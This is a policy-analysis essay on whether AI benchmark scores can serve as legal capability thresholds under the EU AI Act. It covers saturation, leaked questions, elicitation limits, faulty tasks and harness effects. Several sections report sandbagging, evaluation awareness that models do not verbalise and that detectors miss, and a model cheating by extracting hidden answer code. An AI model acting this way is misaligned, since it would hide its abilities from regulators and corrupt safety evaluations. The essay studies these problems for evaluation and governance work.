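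A regulator could handle this fairly easily by repeating the tests for any model close to the threshold. The method is good at distinguishing models well above the threshold from those well below it, and the developers of such models would have little to dispute in court.

### Whether the six benchmarks still separate the best models

Hobbhahn and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models all score within 1 percentage point of its ceiling. None of the four benchmarks in their example was saturated, judging by the scores of the three highest-ranked models, all from OpenAI.

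| Benchmark | o3-mini | o1-preview | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 79.2% | 81.3% | 73.9% |
| GPQA-diamond | 66.2% | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| MATH-level-5 | 95.2% | 73.0% | 88.0% |
| HumanEval | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.9% |

The definition is too strict to be useful. Hobbhahn and colleagues themselves thought that HumanEval had plausibly stopped distinguishing frontier models by May 2025, although these scores are up to 6 points short of the maximum. Tech Jacks Solutions, a second-hand source, reported that leading models were clustered between the high 80s and 90% on MMLU-Pro in May 2026. That is about 10 points below the maximum, so MMLU-Pro still wouldn't count as saturated under the definition, even though it now does little to distinguish the leading models.

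A benchmark with wrong answers in its key can stay in this state indefinitely, because even a model that answers every question correctly will score below 99%. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator lower the ceiling in such cases. A better rule might depend on whether the differences between models near the line exceed the measurement error.

Of the other benchmarks, GPQA-diamond had the most room for scores to rise in early 2025. Scores on MATH-level-5 still differed widely among the top three, but one of them had already reached 95%. The example has no scores for the two engineering benchmarks, and OpenAI found faulty test cases when it audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026.

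Hobbhahn and colleagues predicted roughly this decline, which is why they want to replace saturated benchmarks every six months. But their criteria make replacements hard to find. They suggest more than 100 citations as one sign that a benchmark is generally accepted, and a new benchmark needs time to collect that many. The paper introducing MMLU-Pro had 516 citations by July 2025, when they already thought the benchmark might be almost saturated. They warn that the citation threshold is arbitrary and would let the regulator drop it.

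Each replacement also changes the scale. The number 0.99 applies only to these four benchmarks and 33 models. With a new set, the regulator would have to test the reference model again and recalculate the weights, and it would need access to old models that their developers may have withdrawn. It could no longer compare scores from different years directly.

### Whether a moving line is a fixed legal threshold

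If the Commission adopted the formula in a binding act, crossing the line would change a developer's legal duties, so the line would be a fixed legal threshold for six months. After that, only the method and the Act's definition would stay the same. Because that definition is relative, a permanent number would soon stop matching it.

This flexibility reduces legal certainty. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act already makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category, more a stand-in for what regulators don't know than a concrete threshold. A published formula would reduce uncertainty about the threshold on any given day, but a company planning a release nine months ahead still wouldn't know exactly where the threshold would be.

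The uncertainty mostly favours the developer, though. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect the line to rise as models improve, and consider a lower one counter-intuitive. A developer whose model is below the line today could usually assume it would stay below. But a change of benchmarks could put an unchanged model over the line if it happened to be good at the new ones.

The Commission would have the power to change the threshold through delegated acts. However, Article 97 gives the European Parliament and the Council three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend this by another three. If an act took the full six months to enter into force, it would be due for replacement on the day it began to apply. A delegated act could instead set the method for setting the threshold and have the AI Office publish each new one, but a developer might challenge whether the AI Act allows that.

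The Commission has moved much more slowly than a six-month schedule on the compute threshold, even though that threshold is a single number. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission would brief governments on an update that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, while experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a way for developers to rebut the "systemic" classification.

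If the Commission had adopted the capability method when Hobbhahn and colleagues published it on 10 October 2025, the second revision would have been due in October 2026. Governments could have lobbied over each revision, because the choice of reference model determines which of their companies face the heavier duties. A fixed timetable might make such lobbying easier to resist than an open-ended power to revise, since the Commission would have to justify skipping a revision as well as making one.

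### General ability and danger

A model can be very good at mathematics and programming without being unusually dangerous. Hobbhahn and colleagues avoid the legal dispute over whether high-impact capabilities alone put a model in the Act's top category. They claim only that their method identifies high-impact capabilities, and leave open whether it is suitable for classifying models as posing systemic risk.

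That is a fair limit for a scientific study, but the Commission couldn't leave the question open. Recital 111 of the Act, as the European Commission reproduces it, says that benchmarks should be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. The proposal has some evidence that benchmarks predict generality and capabilities, but none that they predict systemic risk.

Some evidence suggests that general ability predicts danger. According to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model because of its skill in cybersecurity, which appears to come from broader abilities. A model that can understand and modify complex software can also find weaknesses in it. A general score that includes programming may therefore be a reasonable first filter for cyberattack risk.

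The combined score would do much worse with specialised models. ESM3, a model for designing proteins, used about 10^24 operations in training, a tenth of the Act's threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it anyway, because it could help with some stages of making a biological weapon. A protein model can't be expected to do well on questions about mathematics or programming, so neither training compute nor the combined score would identify it. Hobbhahn and colleagues concede that their method is only as general as its benchmarks, and that coding tests, for example, would be no use for assessing biological capabilities.

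### Gaming and leaked questions

A developer might aim for low scores to avoid the extra duties. Hobbhahn and colleagues reply that developers also use these scores to advertise their models to customers, so a low score would damage their reputation. They would also forbid developers to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower scores, and rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch violations. If the regulator ran the test by the same method and got a substantially higher score, the regulator's score would count.

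The further a model is above the line, the more performance its developer would have to sacrifice to get below it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have had to lose 24 points on GPQA-diamond, the benchmark with the largest weight, to fall below GPT-4o, and customers would notice that. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with a combined score of 1.11, would have had to lose less than 4 points. Reputation is therefore a good defence against cheating by the leading companies but a weak one for models just above the line, where the regulator would have to rely on its own tests. Those tests would help less if a model deliberately underperformed no matter who tested it.

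Hobbhahn and colleagues think underelicitation is unlikely on the question sets because the procedure is detailed. They admit that underelicitation would be easier on the engineering tasks, where results depend on the tools around the model.

Questions and answers from public benchmarks end up in training data, and a model can then score well by remembering them. A threshold that triggers duties based on these inflated scores will cover some models whose actual ability falls below it. It will also penalise careless developers more than careful ones, since a company that removes test questions from its training data will get a lower and more accurate score. If only some companies remove them, the ranking no longer reflects ability.

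Hobbhahn and colleagues want public benchmarks so that developers can test their own models. They suggest that the regulator also keep hidden questions, or offer a hidden benchmark through an online interface. A much higher public score would suggest that the model had memorised answers, while a much higher hidden score would suggest that it had deliberately underperformed on the public questions. In a dispute, the hidden questions would probably have to take precedence, and the developer would then be less able to check the result.

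### Other designs for a capability trigger

Two of the three authors also worked on measures that could cover what a general score misses. Vanschoren (2025) examines safety benchmarks in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*. A legislature could combine such benchmarks with a capability threshold. That would address the objection that ability isn't danger, but it would need valid tests of danger, which are harder to build than tests of mathematics. Hovy and Paul Röttger led a study of reach, meaning how many people interact with a model directly. They argue that wide use alone can make a less advanced model harmful, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. For example, a small bias matters more when millions of people encounter it.

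A regulator could also drop the general score and measure each danger separately. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes software that runs models on 19 public benchmarks under fixed conditions and reports a score for each of the four main risks in the EU's code of practice, such as harmful manipulation. Because the legal categories are broad and most benchmarks measure something narrow, its developers link each benchmark to specific harms, and then those harms to the categories. They chose the benchmarks they judged to give the clearest evidence for each risk, but another team could reasonably choose others and get a different score.

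The code takes this more specific approach. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), which questions whether benchmarks can support compliance with the Act, notes that the code lists particular capabilities and propensities (what a model tends to do) that developers must evaluate. Hobbhahn and colleagues mostly leave propensities out of their selection. Their score could help decide which developers must run those evaluations, but it couldn't replace the evaluations.

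*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends a more cautious use of evaluations. Compute would trigger a pause in a training run, because tests can't cover failures that nobody has thought of, and capability results would be used to adjust the compute threshold over time. If a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations falls short of the reference model, as in the Llama result, the threshold may be too low for its purpose. A regulator would need many such comparisons before changing the threshold, but one bad test would do less damage than it could under a direct capability trigger.

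### What the Commission has done

The European Commission hasn't adopted the formula or anything similar, and its consolidated text of Article 51 contains no benchmark score.

Hobbhahn and colleagues wanted a multidisciplinary group of experts to oversee the choice of benchmarks. In June 2026 the European Commission appointed 60 experts to a scientific panel that could do much of this work. The panel's tasks include advising on how to classify and evaluate models. Hobbhahn is a member, according to the Commission.

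On 23 November, the AI Act scientific panel discussed its first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* mentions no plan for a capability threshold to classify models. If the Commission decided to introduce such a threshold, the panel members' two-year terms would be long enough for four six-monthly revisions.

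## Whether a test can show that a capability is absent

The ranking that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose can't show that a low-scoring model is unable to help someone build a weapon. A law that exempts a developer from a duty because its model scored low relies on that claim, and researchers disagree about whether any test could support it.

Those who say "not yet" expect better methods to make it possible to show that a capability is absent. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think that no amount of testing will show this for some dangerous capabilities.

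### The argument, premise by premise

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers test a finished model for danger. Testers list the ways the model could cause harm, design safer stand-in tasks, try to get the model to do them, and take some action if it succeeds. If it fails, they treat the model as probably safe. That inference holds only if the testers thought of every route to harm, performance on the stand-in tasks reflects performance on the real ones, and the testers got the model to show enough of its ability.

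In a companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can set a lower bound on a model's ability, because a model that completes a task can do at least that much. They call such a success conclusive, which is slightly too strong, because a model can also succeed by cheating or by remembering a leaked answer.

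A model's failure on a test does not set an upper bound on its capability, they argue, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have got the best out of it. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a type of memory error) in a security benchmark. After a project called Naptime gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

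Stand-in tasks add another weakness, because a model's failure on one is reassuring only if nobody could do the dangerous task without the skill being tested. If there is another route to the same harm, the model may fail the test and still be dangerous.

Barnett and Thiergart think some of these problems are more permanent than others. Much depends on whether the danger comes from people misusing the model or from the model acting by itself.

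| What has to be true | Misuse by people | A model acting by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have considered every route to harm | Possible, if they can find every route an attacker could | Much harder, since a model may notice routes that people miss |
| Failing the stand-in task means failing the real one | Possible, with enough expertise | Unclear how anyone could show it |
| Testers have drawn out enough ability | Possible, if they have better access than attackers | Unclear, since they must get close to the model's true limit |
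| Warning signs appear before the danger | Nobody can show this yet, but testers can examine the finished model before release | Nobody can show this yet, and a test after training may come too late |

For misuse, the objection is mostly about present practice. Testers need to be better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities, but they don't need to find everything it could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is feasible in principle, at least against amateurs. They think it "extremely likely" that current evaluations miss important threats or draw out too little ability, but they don't estimate how often.

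If a model acts on its own, the objection would apply to any test that infers ability from behaviour. The model might use its abilities better than its testers could, or find a kind of attack that no human has thought of, and nobody can write a test for that.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers both a model giving expert-level help with a weapon and a model evading its developer's control. If Barnett and Thiergart's reasoning is right, a legislature might one day rely on tests to rule out the first capability, but not the second.

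Tests of humans don't establish an upper bound on ability either. Someone who fails a driving test might have passed with a better instructor. Examiners still rely on the result because they know roughly how much another month of lessons helps. To rely on AI evaluations in the same way, a legislature needs to know how much the results improve when testers try harder.

### How far results rise

The most systematic evidence comes from UK AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more computation per task, measured in tokens, than testers usually allow. A model could submit up to 999 answers, and the software replaced its older working notes with a summary when the notes grew too long. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on whether its answers were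 right and five times without.

| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Raised limit, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
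| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software were small partly because the limit less than doubled. HealthBench is better evidence that extra computation sometimes does nothing, because the limit there rose 625-fold. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 of its problems. The gain amounts to about one and a half problems, and it varied widely between models.

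They also drew on earlier tests of ten models on 71 hacking exercises. All ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so the tests had not found the most that any of them could do, even with this one simple method. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, so a fixed budget may understate ability more with each generation.

The scores look better than a user's experience would be, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks. This matters less for hacking, because an attacker can usually tell when an attempt has worked and ignore the failures.

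Other studies suggest that extra computation has limits. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger token budget barely helped one unnamed model on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench did rise with more computation, but on a second security benchmark the best model used about a tenth as many tokens as some other models. If scores stay flat as computation increases, the tester learns that adding more won't help, but better tools still might, as they did for GPT-4 Turbo.

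Some false negatives come from mistakes in how a test is run. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) gives the example of SecEval, a security benchmark that allowed five tokens for each answer. The service running GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The model still scored 0.3%, because the scoring program found letters in the error messages that happened to match the correct answers. With the limit at 16, the model scored 81.4%. A score of 0.3% is suspicious, but a fault that cut the score to 60% would be easier to miss.

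Careful laboratories can fix faults like this one, and regulators can require larger budgets. The evidence therefore supports the view that tests cannot yet show a capability is absent more than the view that they never will. But the gains range from nothing to 95 percentage points, and nobody could have predicted them from the first score.

### When a model recognises the test

Bigger budgets don't solve the problem of evaluation awareness. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

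Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by having another model search the written reasoning for remarks about being tested. This method misses models that recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a UK AISI comparison of two Anthropic models. When testers asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested unprompted in 11.0% of cases, and Opus 4.6 in only 2.3%. Someone who looked only at the unprompted remarks would have concluded that evaluation awareness had fallen.

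Tools that read a model's internal activity might reveal whether it takes a prompt for a test. To check, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model to add a symbol to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. The symbol gave them a label for every prompt, which researchers don't have for ordinary models. They tried three families of these tools, and none recovered the label reliably.

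The result comes from one fairly small model with an artificial habit. The model added the symbol to almost every question on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, but to only 5% of a set of harmful requests, so it was mostly recognising exam questions. Donnelly and colleagues consider that an easy case for the detectors, which makes their failure more discouraging.

Testers probably can't avoid evaluation awareness by examining a model earlier in its training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) covers six open models and compares training stages in one family, where evaluation awareness was already present after pre-training.

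How far this awareness changes results is much less clear. According to a passage that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic weakened the internal signals of it in Opus 4.6. Some kinds of misbehaviour, such as cooperating with harmful instructions, increased modestly, but the effects elsewhere were limited. Donnelly and colleagues cite studies that found larger effects and one that found small effects at most.

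Most of this research measures how a model chooses to behave. Test recognition undermines a capability threshold only if the model also does worse on the test than it could. These studies don't show that leading models do this in tests of dangerous skills, but some testers say they couldn't rule it out. Uuk notes in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) that METR described its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 as "not robust to sandbagging", which means deliberate underperformance.

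### What a large trial could settle

Researchers can measure what people achieve with a model's help, rather than testing the model alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Of the 153 participants, all with little laboratory experience, 77 had access to leading AI models and the internet, and 76 had only the internet. They worked without guidance for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

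The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four participants with AI did (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI making success a quarter as likely or more than twice as likely.

Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. The model estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this sort 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered people's chances of success somewhat or more than doubled them.

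The researchers had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. The tasks proved much harder than that, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An 80% chance would require roughly 630 participants, about four times as many as the trial had, assuming the same one-sided test and the internet group's actual success rate.

AI seemed to help participants make partial progress. More of the AI group than the internet group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. Yet both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

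These results also show the difficulty with stand-in tasks. The developers' models had done very well on written biology tests, but novices with access to them gained little that the trial could detect, so the written tests may have overstated the danger. However, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model, and better-trained users might have gained more from it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The models also date from mid-2025, so a regulator could not apply the result to models from late 2026.

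Still, the trial provides a kind of upper bound, which Barnett and Thiergart say tests can't do. Its results make a fivefold effect on tasks like these very unlikely for novices with four hours of AI training and the models of that summer. A legislature could use such a finding if it were worried only about very large effects, but not if it were worried about a doubling.

### Ways to make a negative result stronger

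Barnett and Thiergart recommend a safety margin, with "red lines" well below the level that would be dangerous if tests were reliable, and a commitment to stop development when a model crosses one. The size of the margin is hard to choose. Suppose the dangerous level is 50% on some test. A 12-point margin, the average gain on FrontierMath, would put the legal threshold at 38%. A 66-point margin, enough to allow for GPT-4 Turbo's improvement on a single attempt, would put it below zero, so the law would cover every model.

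Testers can also remove the safeguards. Refusals can't mask an ability in a model that hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests, and Hong and colleagues used models without the filters that normally block such requests. This rules out safeguards as a cause of failure, but it doesn't fix poor tools or small budgets.

Testers can check more thoroughly by training the model on examples of the dangerous task. If it still does badly, the ability is probably weak or missing. The training may also overcome deliberate underperformance. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this method might work for skills that people can demonstrate, such as exploiting known types of software flaw. It can't work for abilities beyond human skill, because there are no examples to train on.

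Both methods leave the tester with a more dangerous version of the model. If a developer argues that a model is safe because attackers lack the access testers have, that argument fails once someone steals the weights.

EU law now provides for much of this access. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials who evaluate a model can demand its weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's staff have. They can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what they tested. The rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

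Risto Uuk of the same institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had asked for the rules to guarantee access to the model both with and without its safeguards. The adopted article doesn't mention safeguards, but it requires access appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, which would probably cover a version without safeguards if the developer's staff had one.

Access to the weights lets testers retrain the model and study its internal activity. The failure of Donnelly and colleagues' detectors suggests that this access will be less useful until testers have better tools.

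### Who has to prove what

A legislature could write the law so that duties begin only when someone demonstrates that a model has the dangerous capability. Nobody would then have to show that the capability was absent.

Imposing stricter duties only after a capability has been demonstrated suits tests, which are best at showing that a capability is present, but it rewards weak testing. On Humanity's Last Exam, a developer that allowed 64,000 tokens per question would have reported a score about 12 points lower, on average, than one that allowed 5 million, and would have spent less on the test. Under such a law, the less careful developer gets lighter duties, and the first convincing demonstration of the capability might come from an attacker.

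The law could reduce this incentive by counting a demonstration by anyone, including the regulator, an outside researcher or a rival. It could also make poor testing an offence. The EU rules already allow something similar. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market on a *prima facie* finding (one that holds unless someone rebuts it) that the developer has broken the Act. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, so inadequate testing could be the breach, and the Commission wouldn't have to prove the model was dangerous.

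The alternative is to presume that a model has the ability until its developer disproves it. Developers then have a reason to test carefully, because that is the only way to avoid the duty. But they must now show that the ability is absent, which is the original problem.

Barnett and Thiergart would require developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify them to outside experts, and to stop development if the justification was inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability". Yet they also say that nobody knows how to justify the assumption that testers have elicited everything a model can do when acting by itself. Together, these positions would halt development of any system powerful enough to need that justification. That may be the right policy, but a legislature that wants a halt should vote for one openly rather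 than require a test that no developer can pass.

The biology trial shows how much the burden of proof can affect whether a law applies to a model. Suppose a law covered any model that at least doubled a novice's chance of success on a typical task. If the pooled estimate is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13% chance that the true effect was that large.

| Rule | Outcome on this evidence |
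|---|---|
| The regulator must show a doubling with 95% confidence | No duty |
| The court decides what is more likely than not | No duty |
| The developer must show less than a doubling with 95% confidence | Duty applies |

The choice between these rules is political, and better statistics would only narrow the disputed zone. A cautious developer can act voluntarily within that zone, as OpenAI did when it could not rule out a critical level of cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra.

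A legislature could also define the threshold by the effort put into the test. For example, a model might cross the threshold if a qualified team could get an unprotected version to complete a task within four weeks, with further training allowed and a stated token budget. A court could then check whether a team had tried and failed under those conditions, but the legislature would be openly accepting the risk that someone else might do better.

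McFadyen and colleagues advise reporting ability across a range of budgets, which would help legislators choose the figure. They note that results at low budgets indicate what poorly resourced criminals could do, while results at high budgets are more informative about well-funded attackers. Legislators could therefore set a modest budget in a law aimed at novices, and trust a negative result sooner than they could under a law aimed at foreign intelligence services.

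### What would count against each side

If the "not yet" position is right, negative findings should hold up better as methods improve. An institute could check this by keeping the models that its best testers had judged incapable of some task and giving them to new teams with newer tools every year. If all of 60 independent findings held up, the true failure rate would probably be below 5%. If a quarter were overturned, and that share didn't decline from year to year, "not yet" would be hard to defend.

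Researchers could get a quicker answer by planting abilities in models. One team would train a skill into some models and hide it, and a second team would try to identify those models. If the second team repeatedly succeeded, that would be evidence against Barnett and Thiergart's position on misuse, because it would show that testers can tell when they have elicited enough of a model's ability. Repeated failure with full access would be evidence against the view that further training and deeper access will solve the problem.

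Neither exercise would do much to change Barnett and Thiergart's view of models that act by themselves, since nobody can plant an ability that humans don't have. Their claim covers only methods that infer ability from behaviour, so evidence against it would have to come from inside the model. A tool that examined a model's weights and correctly predicted which tasks the model could learn, before anyone tested the model on them, would seriously challenge their argument.

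## Whether tests stay informative for as long as a law needs them

A test that is sound when a legislature adopts it also has to stay useful for as long as the law is in force. The EU's compute threshold dates from 2023 and still applied in November 2026. Hard AI benchmarks have stopped being useful much sooner, partly because models improve and partly because testers find faults in the tasks.

### How fast hard benchmarks run out

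FrontierMath Tier 4 began as 50 research-level mathematics problems that professional mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5 Pro later set a record of 13%, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported a score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had scored 88% on a corrected set of problems by June 2026. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

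The corrected tier has 43 problems, of which Epoch keeps 41 private, so a score of 97.6% means Astra missed one. The benchmark was nearly impossible 14 months earlier and is now nearly solved, so the next model can beat Astra by at most one problem.

Epoch's newest replacement, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), contains 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them unsolved in August 2026. A model must write a proof or disproof that a computer program can check, so the test doesn't need an answer key, which could contain errors. Astra scored highest of the five AIs, solving two conjectures (3%).

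Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October, some of them in the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. Later models may learn published proofs during training, so Epoch suggests comparing those models only on conjectures that were still open when their training data ended. That would already leave as few as 51. A test made of open problems shrinks whenever anyone solves one, even if the model being tested played no part in the solution.

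### What auditors found in the tasks

Epoch corrected FrontierMath because an audit found errors in 42% of its problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 135 of the 350 problems were repaired and another 12 removed. Digital Applied reported that scores rose but rankings stayed broadly the same. The correction would therefore have had fairly little effect on a threshold set relative to other models, but under an absolute threshold the same model could have been below the required score in May and above it in June.

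In 2024, OpenAI had three experts check each candidate task for errors when it created SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports that at least six engineers re-examined each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the automated checks rejected correct work. In one task, the check looked for a function name that the instructions never mentioned.

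That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so a model that was better at programming could improve on it by only about 3 percentage points without passing any of the faulty tasks.

A model could also reach that top range of scores by relying on memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on the release notes of the software it was meant to repair. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of original fixes or task descriptions that they should not have had access to.

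OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. The best score on that benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Five engineers reviewed each suspect task and identified 249 of the benchmark's 731 tasks as broken, while a separate check by AI agents and a researcher found 200.

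The faults in SWE-bench Pro can raise or lower a score, because some checks accept incomplete solutions and others reject correct ones. A model that scores 80.3% has passed about 587 tasks. The engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 that they considered broken.

OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so others have reason to repeat its audits. But a company challenging a legal threshold would commission this kind of review, and its lawyers would need to find far fewer faults than OpenAI did. OpenAI also says capable models now make faults easier to detect. A regulator could use such models to audit a test before adopting it, though the 2024 review of SWE-bench Verified shows that a careful first check can miss many faults.

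### Which result a court would take

Testers can disagree about a model's score even when the tasks are sound. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model takes.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The test result depended mainly on how METR counted cheating attempts.

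| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

If a law had set its threshold at 48 hours, the developer would cite the first row, where the whole interval is below the threshold, and the regulator would cite the last. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

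A court would probably use the figure from METR's standard method, since METR chose that method before it saw the result. But counting cheating as failure lowers the score of a model that cheats on tasks it could have done honestly, so a developer could stay under a legal threshold by leaving the cheating uncorrected. Counting cheating as success would raise a model's score because of faults in the test. The fairest rule might be to close the loophole and run the task again, though this takes time and may expose another loophole.

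The software around a model can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. Its maker, ARC Prize, runs models in two harnesses, meaning the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves. The Standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

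| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra would meet an 80% threshold at every setting in the right-hand column and at none in the left. OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

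ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and the other harness to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A relative threshold needs results from the Standard harness, but a law about what a customer or criminal could do with a model needs results that include the developer's features, because the customer gets them too.

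People easily confuse the two harnesses' scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the other harness. Even the ranking of companies may depend on the software. Claude Opus 5 has a Standard score of 30.16%, but Strands Agents, which makes its own harness, claims to have got 99.95% from the model. If that claim is right, Astra's large lead disappears when each model has suitable software.

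Some tests are less sensitive to the choice of harness. METR employees replying to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post criticizing METR's methods, said they had tried the commercial coding harnesses Claude Code and Codex and found no significant difference from their own. A legislature can't assume that the choice of harness is unimportant, but a regulator can measure its effect before setting a threshold.

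### Too few long tasks

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. METR added the warning in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* found no later update to the page as of 6 October.

There aren't enough long tasks. In January, METR (2026) said that only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and that it had measured how long people took on only five of those. The times for the other 26 are estimates.

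Suppose a court accepted only the five long tasks with measured times, and a model completed three. The exact 95% interval for its success rate on such tasks would run from about 15% to 95%. At the lower rate, a model would have a 2.5% chance of completing three or more, and at the upper rate, a 2.5% chance of completing three or fewer. Even if the model completed all five, the interval would start at 48%, which wouldn't quite establish a success rate above 50%.

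METR runs each task six times, but running five tasks six times each is less informative than running thirty different tasks. On tasks of about the right length for GPT-5, the model always succeeded at a third and always failed at another third. METR bases its published figures on all the tasks by fitting a curve that relates success to task length, but this narrows the intervals only a little. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours, according to Metavert.

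Its 80% time horizon is only about 70 minutes, so a statute would have to fix the success rate as well as the task length. For a crime that an attacker can attempt repeatedly, even a 50% success rate may be too strict. For uses that need a 99% success rate, one of the method's main authors estimates in a note published by METR (2026) that testers would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths.

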